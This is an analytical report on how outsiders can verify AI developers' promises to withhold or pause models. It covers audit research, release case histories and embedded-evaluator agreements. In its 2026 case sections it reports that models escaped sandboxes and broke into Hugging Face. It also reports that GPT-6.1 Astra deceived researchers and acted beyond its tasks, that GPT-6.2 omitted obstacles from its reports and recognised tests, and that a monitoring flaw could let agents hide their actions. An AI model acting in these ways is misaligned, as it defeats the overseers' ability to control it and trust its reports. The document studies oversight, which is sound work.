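In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) studied American banks that federal and state examiners inspect in turn on a fixed schedule, which let them compare how different examiners apply the same rules to the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and the states' leniency was associated with higher rates of bank failure. The study found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. State regulators seemed to give more weight to the local economy. An examiner can therefore be too lenient without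 being corrupt, although the study compares two kinds of agency, not permanent examiners with visiting ones.

Evidence about examiners who work inside banks is more anecdotal. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept teams of examiners at the largest banks, and after the financial crisis it asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision. In his 2009 report, New York Fed staff described excessive deference to the banks and a fear of speaking up. The examiners had extensive access, but they didn't always use it to challenge the bank staff they saw every day.

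The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and limits each posting to seven years, partly to preserve their objectivity. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that, over several years, acid had eaten a deep cavity into the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the commission should have identified or prevented the damage, but that its inspections and assessments had produced inaccurate and incomplete information. This failure of detection does not prove that the plant had captured its inspectors, and one case cannot show how many problems resident inspectors catch early.

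The nuclear industry's own association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, provides a second set of inspectors. King and Lenox note that the institute had twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. An industry's own inspectors can evidently have some influence if they are willing to report to someone with the power to act.

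### Who should select, pay, recheck and publish

The evidence is fairly strong that companies should not choose their own auditors. Gujarat now uses software to assign auditors, which J-PAL says was designed to give neither auditors nor regulators any discretion over the choice. For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop developers shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms.

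Short, Toffel and Hugill conclude in *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) that organisations should not pay their own auditors. Yet under Gujarat's permanent scheme, plants still pay a fixed amount for an auditor they did not choose, so the auditor gains nothing by pleasing them. Where the money comes from may matter less than whether the company can change the amount or switch auditors. Koivula and Tlaie propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers would pay about 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, which would choose and pay the assessors.

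Someone with no stake in the original audit should recheck a random part of it. Gujarat had this done by colleges that could not compete to audit the same plants. Brundage and colleagues want a body to oversee AI auditors, modeled on the one the United States created for financial auditors in 2002, after Enron.

Whether to rotate evaluators is harder to settle. Short and colleagues recommend sending new people, and their results support this. But an evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems, and a newcomer may miss what an experienced colleague would notice. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor has to learn a client's business. Replacing part of a team at a time could preserve some of that knowledge, though none of these studies tested it.

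The evidence on publication is the weakest. Gujarat's auditors sent their reports to the regulator, so a plant could not withhold a bad one, but the experiment didn't vary who could read or edit them. In the neighbouring state of Maharashtra, the regulator publishes star ratings based on its own pollution tests. J-PAL reports that in a pilot, publishing a plant's rating made the regulator more likely to send it a legally actionable notice. Publication may therefore put pressure on the regulator as well as the plant. None of the studies tested a right to redact findings, so the case against letting a developer edit them rests mainly on the theory of paid certifiers and on simple arithmetic about clean reports.

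### What a second auditor could measure at an AI developer

The Gujarat reforms worked in a market with hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. Random assignment does little when only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. The regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity, a power that no private evaluator has. The old audits were also very poor, so evaluators who already do careful work would probably gain less from the same reforms.

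In AI, repeat checks also add a security risk, because a second team would give more people access to a developer's secrets. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists information security among the risks of outside review.

The largest difference is in what auditors measure. The colleges could return to the same chimney within days, use the same instruments and compare the two readings. Some claims about a withheld model can be rechecked in a similar way. A second team could examine the same access logs, count the same accounts or rerun a hacking test on a stored copy of the model. For these claims, a developer and its evaluators could adopt something close to the Gujarat scheme, including bonuses for accuracy.

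A judgment that a model is safe to release combines test results with guesses about what attackers will try, how well safeguards will hold and how much risk is acceptable. Two competent teams could read the same records and disagree, and nobody would know which to reward. Paying them to agree would encourage each to guess what the other will say. Later events are only of limited help, because if a release causes serious harm, people learn of the mistake too late, and if the developer withholds the model, nobody may ever find out whether it would have been safe.

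## Models held back, released or shelved since 2019

Since 2019, developers have eventually released most of the models they held back, or a close successor, and outsiders could then compare a company's earlier claims with how the model behaved. Few of these decisions began as a promise with a stated condition, and the public learned of some only afterwards.

### GPT-2 and an uninvited check

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, in February 2019 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a much smaller version and said it would discuss the decision publicly in six months. It did not commit to a minimum delay or set a condition for releasing the full version.

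The delay cost OpenAI little money because it had no product to sell at the time. OpenAI lost some goodwill among researchers, who complained that they could not check the results, and sceptics called the announcement a publicity stunt.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. Anyone could confirm each release by downloading the model. Partner universities also studied the risks. In a Cornell survey, readers gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the version released in May.

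In a more unusual check, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published their own model in August 2019. It was the same size as the one OpenAI was withholding, and they trained it by following OpenAI's published method, without needing the company's permission, for about $50,000 in cloud computing. Their model performed about as well as the original, so OpenAI's claims about capability were evidently true, and any group with a modest budget could have done the same. The copy could not show why OpenAI had held its model back. Its release also removed most of the reason for withholding the original, since a comparable model was now public.

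When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the danger may have been small all along. Two researchers had already replicated the model by then, but two people could not afford to copy a frontier model today, so only rival developers could repeat this kind of check.

### Claude's delay in 2022

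Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Anthropic then said it had put research first and was deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Anthropic's delay was probably expensive. ChatGPT gained an estimated 100 million users in about two months, and Anthropic entered the market second. In its brief on signalling, CSET interpreted the delay as a costly signal that the company would not cut corners to be first.

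That reading has several difficulties. Anthropic made no public promise in 2022, so the delay could not signal anything until the company disclosed it, and readers then had only Anthropic's word for the dates and the reason. The company may also not have known how much it was giving up, since few people in mid-2022 expected a chatbot to attract so many users. If it didn't know, the delay is poor evidence that it would knowingly make such a sacrifice. A young company without a finished product could also have waited for ordinary reasons.

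Helen Toner, one of the brief's three authors, was on OpenAI's board when she helped write it. Her praise for Anthropic at OpenAI's expense is more believable than praise for her own company would have been, though she had no special access to Anthropic's records. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reprimanded her over the paper. She left the board that month. The boardroom dispute had other causes too, but the episode can't have encouraged insiders to speak well of a rival's restraint.

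### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave outsiders much more to examine in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public. It named its launch partners and let the UK's AI Security Institute test the model. It gave up sales to the public, though paying partners and favourable publicity made up for some of the loss.

The institute's tests were the strongest outside evidence. Mythos Preview passed expert-level hacking tasks 73 per cent of the time. It was also the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control, and it did so in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

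These results support the claim that the model was dangerous, but they are equally compatible with the suspicion that Anthropic was short of chips or wanted attention. The later release does not show whether danger or a shortage of computing power was the obstacle. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class with added safeguards, as would be expected if it had been waiting to make the model safer. But it may also have gained the computing capacity it needed over the same two months, and outsiders could observe only the safeguards.

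The institute's tests also did not cover who was using the model. An evaluator can measure a model's hacking skill without seeing the list of accounts. Anthropic's statements remained the main evidence that only staff and approved partners had access.

### GPT-6 Astra

According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development of a model that is Critical in cybersecurity, not just delaying its release, until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, a model is Critical if, with tools and no human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone.

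On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, describes the response. The company required its strictest security for all work on Astra and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. A significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems. Others continued because the company judged they already met the new standard.

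Outsiders cannot tell whether this satisfied the duty to halt, because they don't know when OpenAI finished specifying the safeguards. OpenAI also writes the specification, so it largely controls how long a required halt lasts.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security measures, on top of the overhead for monitoring, but gave no total. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI benefits if people believe its caution was expensive.

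On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and announced a broad release. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that only a limited group of testers would be able to use the model's full power. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's Astra Just Crossed A Line. Now The Rules Get More Complicated* quotes the company's plan to extend defensive use afterwards through its Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI therefore committed to withholding certain uses of Astra rather than the model itself, and said only that the limit would apply "initially". Financial Express' *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold* adds that OpenAI believed its safeguards had sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, which was the framework's condition for release.

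Outside testers looked at more than capability this time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK institute and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, evaluated whether Astra behaves as its developers intend. The institute also examined how easily overseers could detect misbehaviour by monitoring the model. The card is more than 70 pages long, but less than one page covers internal use of Astra.

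By late October OpenAI had put a second kind of Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on general sale. It was available to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and to outside developers, at $1 per million input tokens. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI claims that Terra keeps Astra's protections and matches Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. The release broke no promise, because OpenAI had never said it would withhold models just because they were rated Critical. But within eight weeks of the first Critical rating, the public's protection depended almost entirely on safeguards built into the product rather than on limits on who could buy it.

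### OpenAI's training pauses

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. Later it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) of its latest models intended for deployment. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to *Path to Astra*, that hold ended on 28 August.

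The September pause followed another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October.

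For those 22 days, OpenAI had not announced that it was training its strongest models again. A rival deciding in mid-October whether to slow down in response to the pause could easily have based its decision on the belief that the pause was still in effect. OpenAI had not promised to announce the restart, and a commitment to do so within a day would have been a small burden.

One part of the agents' attempts to escape is publicly documented. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and the Brotli project released updated versions and a record of the problem. This supports OpenAI's account of its security testing, but it doesn't show whether training had stopped while the tests ran.

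METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organisations, reported on 22 October that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

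### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in late September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled it. According to Gangwar's summary of that report, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026), the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes a milder description from OpenAI, which said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about the work it had done.

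OpenAI's explanation is easier to believe than Anthropic's for Mythos. Saying that a model is too good at hacking also advertises it, whereas few customers want an assistant that exceeds its authority and misreports its work. But the decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI would sacrifice profit for safety, because a company with no interest in safety might also delay a product that business customers would find unreliable.

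By holding back GPT-6.1, OpenAI gave up about seven weeks of sales of a better flagship model while competing with Anthropic for the same customers. On 17 November it released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which outsiders could compare with the reasons OpenAI had given for holding back GPT-6.1.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day of release, and thezvi quotes the main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most alignment tests, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had named this as one of two faults in September. The new model may still have been much better than the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders would need GPT-6.1 Astra's test results to know.

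The card also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves differently under test, even an independent evaluator may judge it too favourably. thezvi argues more broadly that OpenAI is losing ground if scores stay similar while tests become easier for models to recognise. That is a reasonable worry, but it is an inference from the scores.

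Outside testing did improve GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio received access on 26 October and sent OpenAI early findings four days later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, tested with the separate system that screens for biological misuse switched off, that rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the launch and published its findings on 2 December, about two weeks after the launch.

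At the start of December 2026, OpenAI was again training its strongest models, now without internet access. It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and still not released it. GPT-6.2 Astra was available to the public and was the first model OpenAI had released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement. No outsider could tell to what extent GPT-6.2 was a new model or a repaired version of GPT-6.1.

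### A dated promise to release weights

On 6 October 2026, the French developer Mistral offered a preview of Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. News.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, two days before the deadline.

Mistral gave up some control over who could run the model, though its licence limits the commercial loss. Customers may adapt the model and use it in their business, but offering it to others as a service requires a separate licence. Mistral also keeps a specialised security version for selected partners.

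Anyone could download the files to confirm that Mistral had kept its promise. Other claims took more work to check. By the company's own figure, the model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but outsiders can now run their own tests without asking permission.

### What outsiders could confirm

Outsiders most often confirmed developers' claims about what a model could do, and sometimes claims about its safeguards. They seldom learned anything about developers' motives and had almost no direct evidence that a developer was actually withholding a model. They learned how long a developer would hold a model back mainly by waiting until it stopped.

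This probably has as much to do with incentives as with technical difficulty. A developer that announces a dangerous model has good reason to invite tests of the model's hacking skill, because an impressive result supports the announcement. It gains much less from showing an inspector its account list or the minutes of the meeting where managers chose to delay the release.

Developers also tended to release withheld models once others had caught up. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 after others had copied it, and Anthropic released Claude after ChatGPT came out. In the 2026 cases, the companies cited better safeguards instead. The delays have become shorter, falling from nearly nine months for GPT-2 to about two months for the Mythos class and seven weeks for GPT-6.1 Astra, measured from the news about it to the launch of its successor. This is weak evidence of a trend because there are so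 few cases and the models are so different.

| Case | Promise or announcement | Cost to the developer | What outsiders confirmed | What they could not confirm | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Full model held back; public discussion in six months | Some goodwill among researchers | Capability, through an independent copy; each stage of release | Motive | Full release in November 2019 |
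| Claude, 2022 | None at the time | Probably the lead in the chatbot market | That Claude came out after ChatGPT | Motive; how ready the model was in 2022 | Release in March 2023 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No plan for general release; access for partners | Public sales, partly offset by partner fees | Hacking skill | Motive; full list of users | Model of the same class on general release in June |
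| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Advanced cyber uses limited to testers at first | Research delays and monitoring | UK institute and Apollo tested its behaviour | Compliance with the duty to halt; extent of internal use | Cheaper Critical model on general sale by late October |
| OpenAI's training pauses, July to October 2026 | Temporary halts while security improved | Lost training time, amount unknown | Weaknesses in internal systems | Start, extent and end of each pause; whether fixes worked | Training resumed on 1 October, announced on 23 October |
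| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | October launch cancelled | About seven weeks of sales | Little about the model itself | Test results; how closely its successor resembles it | GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |
| Mistral Large 4, October 2026 | Weights public by the end of the month | Some control over use | Publication of the weights | Company's own test figures, which others can now check | Promise kept on 29 October |

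### Scoring companies on what they publish

Individual cases can mislead because famous ones attract the most attention. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked more systematically at 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased weights and reporting publicly on safety.

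The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each company and indicator, they searched the company's own publications up to 31 December 2024 and gave a point if they found enough evidence that the company had done what it promised. The average score was 53 per cent, with a range from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores.

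Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies at zero. This commitment is the most relevant to withholding, because a developer whose weights have been stolen is no longer withholding the model. It had three indicators: security practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights.

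The 11 companies may have protected their weights despite their scores. A company with excellent security scores zero if it publishes nothing about it, and it may have good reason to keep the details from thieves. A company can also score full marks for an impressive published policy that it ignores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept commitments without publishing any evidence, and that companies control their own scores by deciding what to disclose.

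Another limitation is that the researchers, to treat companies equally, used no leaked documents, press reports or outside analysis. If a newspaper had revealed that a company was secretly using a model it claimed to have locked away, the score would not have changed. Scores of this kind measure disclosure well, and they are most accurate for the commitment to report publicly, because publishing is what the company promised to do. Checking for hidden conduct requires someone to look inside the company.

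Some of the zeros may also reflect badly drafted commitments. Several signatories mostly do not develop models, so a promise to guard unreleased weights hardly applied to them. The first seven companies' commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, while the next group's covered models more powerful than each company's own best. Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments, tailored to what each company does, with evidence the public can verify. They also suggest that, six months after signing, companies report what they have done.

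### When the promise itself changes

Outsiders can follow a policy's text much more easily than a company's conduct. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, runs a tracker of changes to AI companies' published policies. In March 2025 the group noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them. The group also pointed out that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had missed its own May 2025 deadline for publishing a finished safety framework. xAI published one in August.

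A tracker like this makes it very likely that somebody will notice when a company weakens a promise, even if the company doesn't announce the change. It cannot show whether the company followed the old text while it was in force, and the company may face little penalty even if somebody notices the change.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause and announced the change itself, so no third party was needed to detect it. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would leave the least careful developers in the lead. It also said that its capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, so tests often did not clearly show whether a model had crossed one. It added that governments had been slow to act, and that no single company could achieve some of the safeguards required at its highest safety levels.

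Ambiguity about whether a model had crossed a line does not by itself justify dropping the commitment, because Anthropic could have drawn clearer lines or paused in doubtful cases. The argument still has some force, since if Anthropic's own scientists could not tell, an outside verifier would have struggled too.

The new policy took effect on 24 February, the same day that Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos. A rewrite on that scale must have taken time to prepare, and the shared date alone doesn't show that Mythos prompted it. An inspector with access to the drafts and internal forecasts could have found out whether managers expected Mythos to trigger the old rule. Anthropic withheld the model from the public six weeks after the new policy took effect, but by then its policy no longer included the rule that obliged it to stop development.

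In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

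A clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after a rival's release is more candid than a promise that looks unconditional but is dropped under competitive pressure. Outsiders can see the release and OpenAI's acknowledgement, but they cannot easily check its judgement about overall risk, which rests on its own evidence. The clause also means that OpenAI's restraint may depend on the least careful of its serious competitors. A verifier could help by checking how the two companies' safeguards compare before OpenAI relaxes its own, if both companies allow it access.

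Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but in late October Help Net Security still used the April 2025 version to explain Terra's rating. Anyone who checks a later release will have to establish which version applied when the managers decided. That would be easier if OpenAI committed to publishing each change before it took effect.

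## The first agreements that place evaluators inside developers

An evaluator who works in a company's offices and can log in to its systems might learn who is using a withheld model and why managers withheld it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to admit embedded evaluators, but on very different terms.

### From pre-release tests to site visits

Outside evaluators used to see a model mainly in the last weeks before its release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged a broad set, including tests of hacking, laboratory planning and deception. METR had less time with OpenAI's o3 than with earlier models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and thought that more effort would have produced higher scores. METR also thought that testing a model's capabilities before deployment was not enough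 to manage its risks. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

More time would have solved only part of the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. For example, a test of the finished model cannot show whether the company monitors every use of it.

With Anthropic, METR instead reviewed the risk reports in which the company argues that its models are safe enough. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February report, and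 the second anticipated changes to Anthropic's text. Such reviews can improve a developer's argument, but the reviewer starts from the argument the developer chose to make.

METR also examined whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each developer a private report, and the developers approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

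In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI's premises to test the company's monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the conditions. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them, and their laptops never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so.

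The other assignment was an investigation of the Hugging Face breach by two METR staff and one Redwood researcher. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, or at most 18 person-days. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers have provided access and tokens, the units in which they sell model use.

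### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and he committed Anthropic to do so even if no other company did (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents, and help assess both the finished products and how companies train their models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day.

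Amodei's wording matters because verifying adherence to commitments can include checking a promise to withhold a model, which testing the model alone cannot do.

At the end of the month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI made a weaker commitment by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the Trump administration. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI describes its own undertaking as an agreement to "independent assessments of our safety controls". A company could satisfy that clause without giving any outsider the access an employee has.

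Negotiations over the details were difficult. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters article, reports that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day.

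### Anthropic's terms

Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic does not share its model architecture with METR because it worries about leaks from evaluators who may also work for other companies. The company says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. The six evaluators are bound by confidentiality agreements, and even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work.

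Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, without revealing the redacted material. This is close to the rule in the earlier example of 100 developers, which let listeners give full weight to an unaltered clean report.

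Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but can still publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It did a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic will consider widening SecureBio's access after that review.

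Accenture's role is less clear. In September Anthropic described Accenture as an embedded evaluator, with its AI business, Faculty, leading the work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes plans for access "comparable to an employee's" and for verifying that Anthropic "is keeping its safety commitments". Both companies expected to invest at least $1 billion in expanding such capacity over five years. But in October Anthropic said that its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

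### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Each has a separate question to answer, and the terms vary widely.

**Apollo Research** has the longest assignment with a stated length. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will assess whether training encourages models to subvert their developer's controls, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

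Apollo will receive relevant code, data and training records, and can query versions of a model saved partway through training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, or for security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

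OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Apollo cannot freely publish what OpenAI employees tell it, according to the rule quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. For example, Apollo could publish an engineer's claim that a team switched off a monitor in August if OpenAI formally attested to it or Apollo could establish it independently, perhaps from system logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A refusal would look bad, as silence does in the models of disclosure, but readers would not know whether OpenAI was protecting a trade secret or hiding a broken rule.

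METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures the company's tests may have missed. It can choose its own priorities and experiments within that run. OpenAI concedes this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. The two have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

**Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December examining how good OpenAI's internal alignment tests are. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the agreement in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts. They can ask for more, and will publish their requests and which ones OpenAI declined. OpenAI may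 approve or reject each member of Transluce's team.

Transluce controls its own report, but it cannot publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will give the full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

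**Goodfire**, which develops ways to interpret the internal workings of AI models, will monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and help improve alignment. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. The work resembles specialist engineering help more than an audit.

| Evaluator | Who selects it | Payment | What it sees | Whom it may interview | What it may publish |
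|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes none for risk assessments | Most internal risk material; no customer data, privileged material or architecture | Staff, much as a colleague would | Its findings, with narrow redactions it can dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | – | Material for one chapter of a risk report | – | What Anthropic approves |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Both companies to invest in expanding capacity | Employee-like access planned, but less than METR at first | Staff, under the original plan | Less than METR at first |
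| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | – | Selected models, code and training records | Staff selected by OpenAI | Two reports, with limits on evidence and on what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR takes none for risk assessments | Records and saved versions from one training run | – | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | None; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Findings on released models, with redactions |
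| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | – | Internal workings of models in training | – | Some findings; main audience is OpenAI |

The developer chose the evaluator in every case, as in the old Gujarat audits, where this was the feature that most worried researchers. METR and Transluce, at least, would not lose a fee if they displeased the developer.

The length of a visit also affects how much an evaluator can deter. If an inspector has a 10 per cent chance each month of finding a continuing breach, as in the earlier example, a six-week visit would find it about 15 per cent of the time, a four-month visit 34 per cent and a full year 72 per cent. A developer that knew the dates could also delay a breach until the inspectors had left. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would add a little deterrence.

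### How the terms measure up

In September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed, in a personal capacity, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions. The signatories included Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff. Both organisations later accepted terms from OpenAI that fall short of the letter's conditions.

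The letter's first condition is independence. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, have no other significant commercial business with the developer, and take no payment that depends on their findings. METR comes close to meeting this condition at Anthropic, and Transluce keeps formal control of its report at OpenAI. SecureBio does not meet the condition because it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture may not meet it either, depending on what other business it does with Anthropic.

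The signatories also want several organisations with different views. OpenAI has more evaluators, four to Anthropic's one at the highest tier, but they mostly study different questions and so have few chances to contradict each other. Two teams examining the same logs separately would provide a better check.

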